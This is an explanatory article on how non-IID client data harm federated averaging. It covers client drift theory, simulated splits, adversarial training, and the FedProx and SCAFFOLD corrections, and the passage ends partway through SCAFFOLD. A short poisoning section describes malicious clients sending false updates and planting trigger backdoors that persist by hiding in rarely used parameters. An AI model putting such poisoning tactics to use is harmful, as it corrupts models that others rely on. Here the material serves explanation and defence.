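# Data heterogeneity in federated learning and the fragility of averaged models

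## How federated averaging works and how data differ between devices

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many devices or institutions hold separately. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a single global model. The data stay with the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) and set out the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

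Phone keyboards illustrate why developers use federated learning. A model that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. Public text is a poor substitute, because people write differently in chats than in encyclopedias. Nobody has to label the typed text either, since the next word a person types is the right answer. Gathering this text in a data centre would create one large target for thieves. In federated learning, clients send model updates instead, and the server can discard each update after the single training round that uses it. These updates are still not perfectly private. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple word-count model can reveal exactly which words a person entered. Hospitals and banks often use federated learning because the law does not let them pool their records.

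According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Google has used federated learning on Android for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions, text selection and quick replies. Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Groups of hospitals have used it to model medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud. The rule that data never leave the device has begun to loosen. In the newest system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, phones encrypt the training data and upload them to a server, where only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt them, inside secure hardware. Most research still keeps the data on the device, and Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*, still describe FedAvg as the default.

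### One round of federated averaging

Let K clients hold n examples between them, of which client k holds nₖ. Write w for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Fₖ(w) for the model's average loss (its error score) on client k's examples. FedAvg looks for the w that minimises

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

where the sum runs over all K clients. Ordinary training would minimise the same quantity if someone pooled all n examples in one place. The formula counts examples and not people, so a client with 1,000 examples pulls ten times as hard as a client with 100.

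A round then goes as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients and broadcasts the current global model, wₜ, to them.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy. It splits its examples into batches of size B and, for each batch b, moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss and η sets the length of the step. It goes through its data E times, which makes about E·nₖ/B steps.
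3. The client uploads its new parameters, wᵏ.
4. The server takes the weighted average, wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wᵏ, with n now counting only the examples of the clients that took part. The next round starts from there.

Suppose a client with 300 examples returns a value of 2 for a parameter, and a client with 100 examples returns 6. The new global value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

If every client took just one step on its full data, the average would equal one step of gradient descent on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues call that version FedSGD. In FedAvg, they let clients take many steps between rounds because communication is the bottleneck, since phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less and take part only while charging on unmetered wifi. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, a convolutional network needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy when every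 client had a random share of the digits. FedAvg needed 20 rounds, with five local passes in batches of ten. The extra local steps also cause client drift, the movement of each local copy towards what suits its own client.

Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on where their training started. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting points and averaged their parameters, the resulting model performed worse than either classifier. When both classifiers started from the same point, the averaged model performed better than either, which is why every round of federated averaging begins by sending the same model to the participating clients. However, each classifier was trained on a random sample of the same digit dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when clients' data differ.

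### Kinds of heterogeneity

Examples are IID when they are drawn independently from the same distribution. Data on people's phones are not IID, unlike digits assigned to clients at random. Let Pₖ(x, y) be the distribution of client k's inputs x and labels y. The data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, when Pₖ differs between clients.

Under label skew, the mix of classes, Pₖ(y), differs between devices. A teenager types emoji that a solicitor almost never uses, and a cancer centre holds more scans with tumours than a general hospital. Under feature shift, the classes may be equally common everywhere but look different, so Pₖ(x | y) varies. Differences between cameras are the usual cause. Pang and colleagues use retinal photographs as a natural case, because clinics collect their images in different ways even when the disease is the same.

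Clients can also attach different labels to the same input, which means that Pₖ(y | x) varies. After "see you at the", one person types "pub" and another "gym". No single model can be right for both unless something else in the input distinguishes them, however well the server averages. (Terminology is untidy here: Pang and colleagues call this concept drift, a name that other researchers give to feature shift.)

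Finally, clients hold unequal amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues created 1,146 clients from the speaking roles in Shakespeare's plays. A few of these roles have a great many lines, while many have only a handful. Real federations combine all of these differences, and the mixture changes with the time of day. For example, phones of American and British English speakers tend to charge at different hours, so a round of training may draw mostly on one group.

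### How experiments imitate the differences

Real federated datasets are scarce, so most researchers split an ordinary dataset among simulated clients. The crudest method limits the number of classes each client has. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, divided it into 200 pieces of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had only two digits. With this split, the FedAvg settings that had previously needed 20 rounds needed 229.

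A more common method uses the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws each client's class mix q from Dir(αp), where p is the overall class mix and α is a concentration parameter. A very large α gives every client the same mix, and an α near zero gives each client a single class.

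*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that splits the data among clients one class at a time. With five clients, the draw for one class might be 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03, so client 2 receives 52% of that class and client 5 receives 3%. Repeating the draw for every class leaves clients with different amounts of data as well as different mixes of classes.

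Values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 generally produce highly skewed clients, according to *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues found published experiments using values from 0.01 to 10,000. The two recipes may produce different skew at the same α, so it helps when researchers also report how much the clients' data distributions differ. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a split among 30 clients at α = 1,000 has a distance of zero.

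All these recipes act on labels alone. In *Federated Dataset Simulation*, Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026) argue that real clients also differ in how the classes look, and that label-based splitting cannot work for tasks such as outlining the objects in a scene, where one image contains many classes. They grouped images by visual similarity, using a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers and a clustering algorithm to form one group per client. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, ten such clients were 146 apart by the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of difference between image collections. The distance was 39 for a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1 and 6.6 for a random split. A split with extreme label differences can therefore have fairly mild differences in appearance. Siomos and colleagues also note that some visible differences, such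 as added noise or rotation, usually do little to make training harder, since a model can learn to ignore them.

Nguyen and colleagues add two further omissions, the long tail of client sizes and clients coming and going. They conclude that experiments with a fixed α tend to overestimate accuracy and stability, and they prefer natural splits by writer, user or hospital. This is sensible advice, though natural splits are not always harder. When McMahan and colleagues treated each role in the Shakespeare data as a client, FedAvg reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when they divided the lines evenly at random. They suspect that long local training helped because a few roles had a lot of text. An artificial split can exaggerate the difficulty as well as hide it, so results from clients that each hold images of only two digits deserve some suspicion.

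### Four separate failures

When people call an averaged model fragile, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The model may have low accuracy on the training clients' own pooled data, which a test on held-back examples from those clients will reveal. Or it may do well on that data but badly on a new population, meaning people, devices or inputs that played no part in training. Such gaps are likely in deployment. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model on its older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed over 38 days, and phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected. The other 27 million devices would get a model trained only on other people's typing.

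The remaining two failures require an attacker, who may either feed altered inputs to a finished model or damage the model by taking part in its training.

### Adversarial examples and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it but a person still sees the original class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions black and white stickers on road signs that fooled a sign classifier.

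The standard way to make such examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned into the usual yardstick. Training uses the gradient of the loss to change the parameters. PGD keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to change the input. It starts from a random point x′ close to the original input x and repeats

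x′ ← Π( x′ + γ · sign(∇ₓL(w, x′, y)) )

Each pass moves every pixel by γ in whichever direction raises the loss L. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a fixed limit, ε, from its original value. The attacker needs the model's gradients for this, and any client in federated learning can compute them because it receives the full model at the broadcast. An outsider without the model can try a transfer attack, making the examples on a substitute model and using them against the real one.

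Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a specified attack with a set limit. The two can differ greatly. Mądry and colleagues tested an ordinary MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 99.2%. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a single-step attack that could change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

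Their remedy, adversarial training, changes the goal of training itself. In the centralised case, with all data in one place, it solves

min over w of E( max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) )

where E is the average over examples (x, y) and S is the set of changes δ that stay within the limit. The inner maximum asks for the worst allowed change to each example, and PGD finds it approximately. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those worst cases. In practice the trainer replaces every batch with its PGD version and carries on as usual. If the loss really were small for all allowed changes, no attack within the limit could succeed. PGD cannot prove that it has found the worst one, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, the runs ended at very similar losses, which is decent evidence that much worse changes are hard to find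 by following gradients.

On CIFAR-10 they trained against seven-step PGD with a limit of 8 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. Clean accuracy came to 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Robust accuracy depended on the attack:

| Attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Seven-step PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
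| Single-step attack | 56.1% |
| Seven-step PGD | 50.0% |
| Twenty-step PGD | 45.8% |

A robust accuracy is nearly meaningless unless the attack is also reported, because a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Adversarial training with seven attack steps per batch needs roughly eight gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. It also needs larger networks. The smallest networks in these experiments could learn with ordinary training, but with adversarial training they learned only to give the same answer for every input. These requirements are hard to meet on phones, which have limited computing power and little room for large models.

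### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training examples, for instance by swapping their labels. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model directly, which in federated learning means sending the server a false update. A malicious client can do either. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that it can also choose its own loss function, learning rate, batch size and number of local passes, and coordinate with other malicious clients.

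The weighted average does not itself protect against this. If the client with 100 examples in the earlier illustration returns 1,000 instead of 6, the global value jumps from 3 to 251.5. A server could easily spot such a crude update, so serious attackers keep theirs within a range that looks normal. Some attackers try to wreck the model's overall accuracy, which usually requires control of a large percentage of the clients, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Others use targeted attacks to change the predictions on a few chosen inputs, or backdoors to make the model misclassify any input that contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, but attackers can make them last longer by hiding them in parameters that the model rarely uses.

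## Why averaging separately trained models can miss the shared optimum

Averaging can also fail when every client is honest, because client drift means the average of the local models may not be the model with the lowest average loss. This can happen even when the model has a single parameter.

### Two clients and one parameter

Let two clients hold equal amounts of data, with losses

F₁(w) = w²/2 and F₂(w) = 2(w − 1)²

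Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 1. The average loss is f(w) = w²/4 + (w − 1)². Its slope, w/2 + 2(w − 1), is zero at w = 0.8, so that is the best shared value. It lies closer to client 2's minimum because client 2's loss curves four times as sharply, so it rises four times as much as client 1's over the same distance from its minimum.

Now let both clients run gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The slope of F₁ is w, so each step takes client 1 from w to 0.9w. The slope of F₂ is 4(w − 1), so each step multiplies client 2's distance from 1 by 0.6. After H local steps from a shared starting value w, client 1 has 0.9ᴴw and client 2 has 1 + 0.6ᴴ(w − 1). The server averages them:

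new w = ½ [ 0.9ᴴw + 1 + 0.6ᴴ(w − 1) ]

FedAvg settles at the value that a round leaves unchanged. Setting the new w equal to the old one and solving gives

w = (1 − 0.6ᴴ) / [ (1 − 0.9ᴴ) + (1 − 0.6ᴴ) ]

| Local steps per round (H) | FedAvg settles at | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.248 |
| Until convergence | 0.500 | 0.3125 |

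Averaging can move the model away from the shared optimum even when training starts there. Suppose the server broadcasts the optimum, 0.8. The two slopes there are 0.8 and −0.8, so with one local step the clients' moves cancel. With ten steps, client 1 moves to 0.279, while client 2 starts only 0.2 from its own minimum and stops at 0.999. The average is 0.639, and later rounds bring it down to 0.604. Client 2's steeper loss should give it more influence, but its slope flattens as it approaches its minimum. If both clients train to convergence, the server receives only 0 and 1, which contain no information about which client's loss rises more steeply away from its minimum.

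A smaller step size reduces the error but slows convergence. With ten local steps of 0.01, FedAvg settles at 0.778, where the average loss is only 0.2006. Each round closes 22% of the remaining distance to that value, compared with 82% for ten steps of 0.1. A single step of 0.1 closes 25%, so the ten small steps lose the speed advantage that local training was supposed to provide.

Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, proved that the same thing happens with any smooth losses that are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. With exact gradients and small enough steps, FedAvg converges to a single point. Extra local steps bring it there in fewer rounds but can move the point away from the optimum w*. For one parameter, the error is approximately

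η(H − 1)/2 × average over clients of [ (Fₖ″ − f″) Fₖ′ / f″ ]

with all slopes and curvatures taken at w*. The two clients have curvatures of 1 and 4, which average 2.5, and slopes of 0.8 and −0.8. The average in the formula is then −0.48, and for ten steps the predicted error is −0.216. The exact error is −0.196. According to the formula, this error appears only if clients differ in both slope and curvature. If the two losses had the same curvature, FedAvg would settle at the optimum however long the clients trained. Mangold and colleagues also found a separate error that comes from the randomness of small batches, and this one can appear even when all clients have identical data.

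### Measures of disagreement

Most theory summarises the differences between clients in one number, the gradient dissimilarity. In the version that Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, use, K equally weighted clients have dissimilarity (G, B) if, for every w,

(1/K) Σₖ ‖∇Fₖ(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇f(w)‖²

At the shared optimum ∇f is zero, so G² must be at least the clients' average squared gradient there. In the two-client example this average is 0.64, so G is at least 0.8.

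Another measure is the lowest average loss that a single model can achieve, f(w*), minus the average of the lowest losses that clients could reach with separate models, Σₖ (nₖ/n) min Fₖ. The gap is 0.2 for the two clients, since each could reach zero loss alone. If the gap is zero, a single model is best for every client. Every client's gradient is then zero at that model, so local training with exact gradients leaves it unchanged.

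Karimireddy and colleagues proved that disagreement can slow FedAvg badly. For any G and any minimum curvature μ, there are strongly convex losses on which FedAvg with two or more local steps has an error at least on the order of G²/(μR²) after R rounds, even if every client participates in every round and computes exact gradients. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 then takes ten times as many rounds. Plain gradient descent, with one step per round, needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each such cut. FedAvg is slower because it has to use much smaller steps to limit the drift.

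The theorem concerns the worst case, so a large G does not always do harm, even though Karimireddy and colleagues write that G exactly determines the slowdown. For example, if two clients have the losses w²/2 and (w − 100)²/2, their gradients at the optimum are 50 and −50, so G is at least 50. FedAvg still converges to the optimum, w = 50, for any number of local steps, because the curvatures are equal and the clients' errors cancel.

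### When clients take different numbers of steps

So far, the clients have all taken the same number of steps, which is unusual in practice. FedAvg fixes the number of passes through the data, so a client with ten times as many examples takes ten times as many steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved that FedAvg then moves toward the minimum of a different function from the intended one. They call this objective inconsistency.

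Their simplest case gives every client a loss of the same shape, Fₖ(w) = ½‖w − eₖ‖², where eₖ is the client's own best model. The best shared model is the plain average of the eₖ. If client k takes τₖ steps per round, FedAvg with a small step size converges instead to

Σₖ τₖeₖ / Σₖ τₖ

Suppose two equally weighted clients have quadratic losses with the same curvature and minima at 0 and 1. Their average loss is lowest at 0.5. If the second client takes three small local steps for every one the first takes, repeatedly averaging their models leads to a point near 0.75 instead.

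More generally, a client's effective weight is its share of the data multiplied by its number of training steps. If every client makes the same number of passes over its data, both factors grow with the size of its dataset, so a client with ten times as much data as another has about a hundred times the weight instead of ten. People who use their phones heavily may therefore have more influence on the model than the stated objective gives them.

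Smaller steps do not fix this. For smooth losses, including the non-convex losses of neural networks, Wang, Liu and colleagues bound the squared gradient of the true objective by a term that shrinks as training continues plus a constant term, 2χ²κ². χ² measures the distance between the intended and effective weights, and κ² is a form of gradient dissimilarity. They also construct a case in which an error of this order never goes away. In general, the error disappears only if all clients do the same amount of work or have identical losses.

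The loss of accuracy can be considerable. "Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization" reports an experiment that split CIFAR-10 among 16 clients with α = 0.1, so that clients took from 16 to 408 steps per round. FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy, and the paper's method, FedNova, raised this to 66.3% by correcting the weights.

### What happens in neural networks

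Neural network losses are not bowl-shaped, so the damage from averaging has to be measured. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of ten spoken keywords. They divided each dataset evenly among ten clients, all of which took part in every round. Each client held a random mix of classes, two classes or one class, depending on the experiment. For comparison, they trained the same networks centrally with batches ten times as large, because each round of FedAvg averages the work of ten clients.

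When each client held a random mix of the data, FedAvg almost matched central training on CIFAR-10, with 80.8% accuracy against 81.5%. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% with two classes per client and 43.9% with one. Smaller batches, which mean more steps per round, increased the largest drop in accuracy to 51 points on CIFAR-10 and 55 on the keyword data. But making five local passes instead of one made almost no difference (44.4% on CIFAR-10 with one class per client), so the number of steps alone does not explain the results.

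In another test, FedAvg started from a network that central training had already fitted to the data. With one class per client, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.7%. Similarly, when the server broadcast 0.8 to the two clients, it got 0.639 back.

Zhao and colleagues explain the losses by weight divergence, the relative distance between the weights that FedAvg produces and those that central training produces from the same starting point:

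‖w(FedAvg) − w(central)‖ / ‖w(central)‖

"Federated Learning with Non-IID Data" proves an upper bound on ‖w(FedAvg) − w(central)‖, the distance between the weights of the averaged model and those of a model trained on all the data in one place, after each round. The bound has two parts. The first is the distance left over from the previous round, multiplied by a factor of at least one. The second is new divergence, which depends on how far each client's class proportions, Pₖ(y), are from those of the whole population, P(y). The paper measures this difference by summing |Pₖ(y) − P(y)| over all classes, and calls the sum the earth mover's distance. With ten equally common classes, it is 0 for a client with equal shares of all ten and 1.8 for a client with only one.

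They then trained networks on splits at eight different distances, with five splits for each. Average test accuracy after 500 rounds was as follows (one distance, 0.36, is left out because it barely differs from zero):

| Distance from the overall class mix | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Spoken keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.72 | 98.5% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
| 1.08 | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
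| 1.44 | 98.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 96.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Most of the drop in accuracy occurs near the top of the distance scale. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 1.62 means that 91% of each client's images come from a single class, and 1.764 means 98.2%. Letting clients keep 9% of their images from other classes therefore raises accuracy by 25 points. The well-known losses of 50 points or more occur under conditions that few real clients face.

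Weight divergence also explains less than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues measured it after only one round in these experiments, and two networks can have very different weights but be equally accurate. The experiments show that divergence and lost accuracy both grow with label skew, but not that one causes the other.

*Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) reports the same broad pattern. Accuracy on every dataset was highest with IID data. As α became smaller, accuracy fell and the learning curves became more erratic.

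### Which layers drift most

In Zhao and colleagues' networks, the class distance affected the first convolutional layer and the last fully connected layer most. Later work points mainly to the last layer, the classifier, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class.

Softmax converts a classifier's class scores into probabilities that add up to one, so training on a photograph of a cat raises the cat score and lowers all the others. A client with no deer photographs lowers the deer score on every image it trains on, and nothing in its data raises it again. *OvA-LP* (2025) adds that this coupling between classes makes gradients noisier under label skew.

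In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how similar each layer's outputs were across ten clients' networks given the same test images, after FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1. Deeper layers were less similar across clients, and the classifier was the least similar. *Internal Cross-layer Gradients for Extending Homogeneity to Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (2023) also reports lower similarity in the deeper layers of larger networks, both residual networks and vision transformers.

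To find out how much the classifier matters, Luo and colleagues froze the rest of the finished global model and retrained only the classifier on the pooled training data. A real server could not do this, but it works as a diagnosis:

| Concentration α | FedAvg | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 58.6% | 64.7% |
| 0.05 | 52.3% | 57.5% |

Retraining only narrowed the accuracy gap between the mildest and the most severe skew from 16.3 to 15.0 points, so most of the gap probably comes from the layers below the classifier. This does not quite support their conclusion that the classifier is the main reason for the loss of accuracy.

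Some of the damage to those lower layers may come from the classifier. Backpropagation computes gradients by passing an error signal down from the last layer. *Federated Learning with Feedback Alignment* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much two clients' updates to a layer can differ, and this bound grows with the differences between their weights and error signals in the layer above. Biased classifiers could therefore make the clients' lower layers diverge more, but an upper bound doesn't show how much they actually diverge.

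*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) examines the inside of the averaged model in more detail. In its main experiment, ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05. The global model classified 43% of test images correctly, but only 0.5% of aeroplanes and no cats or deer. The researchers then searched for each class's circuit, a small set of channels that is enough to recognise the class. When they switched off all other channels, the cat and deer circuits each recognised 100% of the images in their class.

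This doesn't prove that the knowledge survived averaging, because a circuit that answered "cat" to every image would get the same score. Two other tests in the same work give better evidence. A new classifier trained on the frozen features did much better than the model's own, and retraining the existing classifier on just 200 images, 20 per class, restored part of the lost accuracy. However, the share of channels that the clients' circuits for the same class had in common fell from about 0.80 with IID data to 0.45 with non-IID data. Averaging seems to leave much of what the clients learned in the network, while damaging both the features and the classifier's ability to use them.

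Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGradFilter*, looked for patterns within layers instead. They listed each layer's gradient as a sequence of numbers and split it into ten frequency bands, as an engineer would split a sound. Low frequencies correspond to changes shared by long runs of neighbouring weights. The lowest band held 51% of the disagreement between clients when the data were nearly IID and 72% at α = 0.1. Total disagreement grew about 2.5-fold, and this band accounted for four fifths of the increase. In the one network tested, a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, clients thus seem to disagree mostly through broad shifts in a layer's weights. The frequencies depend on the order in which the weights are listed, so they reveal little about what the clients disagree on.

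### The error from sampling a few clients

Client drift happens even when every client takes part in every round. Large federations have a further problem, because each round includes only a few clients, whose combined data may differ considerably from the whole population's. In *FedEve*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) call this problem period drift and define it as the expected squared distance between the average gradient of the sampled clients and the gradient of f.

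Suppose the server in the two-client example picks one client at random each round, and that client takes one step. From 0.8, the model moves to either 0.72 or 0.88. These average 0.8, so random sampling introduces no systematic error here, but it keeps the model from settling. Client drift instead makes the model settle at the wrong point. Long local training also makes the swings from sampling larger. With ten steps instead of one, the model jumps from 0.8 to either 0.279 or 0.999.

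Karimireddy and colleagues' upper bound on the number of rounds FedAvg needs to reach an error ε has separate terms for client drift and client sampling. For strongly convex losses, the drift term grows as 1/√ε and the sampling term grows as 1/ε. The sampling term disappears if all clients take part. Otherwise, it eventually dominates as ε shrinks.

Shen and colleagues tested this by running FedAvg with IID data, with each kind of drift alone, and with both. At α = 0.01, client drift alone gave results close to those for IID data. Period drift alone made training unstable, and the combination was worst. Their results on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from about 3,400 people, show a similar pattern. With ten clients per round, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 reduced accuracy from 83.6% to 74.5%. Increasing local training from one pass to five at α = 0.01 reduced it by less than two more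 points.

Client drift can still be severe by itself, as it was in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where all ten clients took part in every round. The amount of local training may explain the difference. Each of their CIFAR-10 clients had 5,000 images, while each person in FEMNIST contributed about 200, which leaves far fewer local steps for the models to drift.

### Why FedAvg often does better than the theory predicts

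FedAvg often does well on real data, as it did on the Shakespeare roles. If disagreement between clients were as harmful as the worst-case theorems allow, we would expect it to struggle on most such data. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that gradient dissimilarity is too pessimistic because it measures how far each client drifts but not whether the drifts cancel.

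The two-client example was designed to keep the clients' drifts from cancelling, by giving the client with the sharper curve the minimum at the larger w. If we add two clients with the curvatures swapped, F₃ = 2w² and F₄ = (w − 1)²/2, the best shared value becomes 0.5, and FedAvg settles there for any number of local steps. Individual clients drift as far as before, but their drifts cancel because curvature is no longer correlated with the position of the minimum.

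Wang, Das and colleagues propose measuring the drift that remains after the clients' drifts cancel in the average. Every client starts at the shared optimum w* and takes H steps, and the resulting models are averaged. The average drift at optimum, ρ, is the distance between this average and w*, divided by ηH. For the original two clients with ten steps, ρ is (0.8 − 0.639)/(0.1 × 10), or about 0.16, and it falls to zero when the two extra clients are included.

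They proved that for strongly convex losses, heterogeneity affects their error bound only through ρ. If ρ is zero, FedAvg's guaranteed convergence rate is the same for heterogeneous data as for identical data. ρ is nearly zero in linear regression when all clients share the same true relationship between inputs and labels, plus random noise. The clients' inputs can differ greatly and the noise can make gradient dissimilarity arbitrarily large, but the errors average out across clients. With M clients of n examples each, ρ shrinks as 1/√(nM), while dissimilarity shrinks only as 1/√n.

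They then estimated ρ for neural networks trained on FEMNIST and on next-word prediction for posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. The estimates of ρ stayed close to zero as the number of local steps grew. At rounds 50 and 100 of training on FEMNIST, the standard bound was about ten times larger than the actual averaged error.

This is good evidence that the usual theory overestimates the problem on data that divide naturally by user. The results on extreme splits still stand, and Wang, Das and colleagues accept that heterogeneity slows FedAvg there. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a pretrained network in effect tested drift near an optimum, and with one class per client the drift was large enough to ruin the model.

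Averaging can also fail when clients share the same true relationship, if the model is more flexible than a straight line. In *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange*, Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. All clients had solutions to the same equation, but their input ranges did not overlap, and FedAvg failed. A client's data don't constrain its network's outputs on inputs it never sees, so local training can degrade what the model learned about those inputs from other clients.

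How clients train also matters. *Federated Learning of Car Aerodynamics Surrogates with Spectral Optimizers* (2026) compares the length of the averaged update with the average length of the clients' own updates. In FedAvg the ratio was 87% with one local pass and 80% with sixteen, so the clients mostly moved in similar directions. With Muon, a newer optimiser that makes updates more even across directions, the ratio was 60% with one pass and 36% with sixteen. These measurements come from the fifth round only, and a low ratio is not a fault in itself, since single steps should cancel completely at the exact optimum of the two-client example.

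The starting point may matter even more. *Federated Lightweight Fine-Tuning* (2026) started FedAvg from a pretrained model and reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. At the same level of skew, Luo and colleagues' smaller network, trained from scratch, reached 58.6%. The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the whole gap to pretraining, but label skew clearly does not have to ruin a model that starts with good features. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy still dropped to 74.2% with four clients, but it recovered with more clients.

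Wang, Das and colleagues suggest giving clients personalised models in federations where ρ is very large, instead of designing more elaborate ways to train a single model.

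## Methods that keep local training close to the shared goal

Client drift can pull the averaged model away from the shared optimum. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing the local training rule, the averaging, the data and the starting point. The two clients with minima at 0 and 1 serve as a test case. Their shared optimum is 0.8, but FedAvg with ten local steps and a learning rate of 0.1 settles at 0.604.

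### FedProx: a penalty on distance

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, proposed FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's loss. In round t, client k minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

where wₜ is the global model it has just received. Each local step becomes w ← w − η[∇Fₖ(w) + μ(w − wₜ)], so the pull back towards wₜ grows with distance. With μ = 0 this is ordinary local training. The penalty adds no communication, since every client already has wₜ.

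For the two clients, ten local steps of 0.1 give the following:

| μ | FedProx settles at | Average loss there | Remaining distance closed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.604 | 0.248 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.642 | 0.231 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.727 | 0.207 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.759 | 0.202 | 19% |

A larger μ brings the model closer to 0.8 but slows progress, and no finite μ gets it there. In this example, cutting the step size to 0.01 works slightly better than the largest penalty. The model settles at 0.778 and gets there a little faster.

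Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when clients take different numbers of steps. A stronger penalty makes the clients' effective weights more equal but slows training. When ημ reaches 1, the weights are correct, but a round of local training counts for only one step.

FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which servers running FedAvg often discard. Its best-known result, an average gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy over FedAvg, comes from experiments by Li and colleagues in which 90% of the selected devices failed to finish their local training in time. Only FedProx used their updates, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone. The penalty separately stabilised some runs that otherwise diverged.

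Choosing μ takes some trial and error. Of four candidate values, the best was 1 on three datasets, 0.01 on another and 0.001 on the last. Li and colleagues suggest raising μ by 0.1 whenever the loss rises and lowering it by 0.1 after the loss falls for five rounds in a row.

### SCAFFOLD: subtracting each client's bias

FedProx's penalty resists all movement, including movement towards the shared optimum. SCAFFOLD, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, tries to remove only the part of the movement that is peculiar to each client. Client k keeps a record cₖ of its recent average gradient, and the server keeps c, the average of these records. A local step is then

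w ← w − η[∇Fₖ(w) − cₖ + c]

If cₖ is close to the client's current gradient, the two cancel, and the client moves in the direction given by c, which approximates the gradient of the average loss. After H steps the client has moved from wₜ to wᵏ, and it updates its record:

new cₖ = cₖ − c + (wₜ − wᵏ)/(Hη)

The last term is the average corrected gradient over the round. Adding cₖ − c removes the correction, leaving the average of the client's own gradients.

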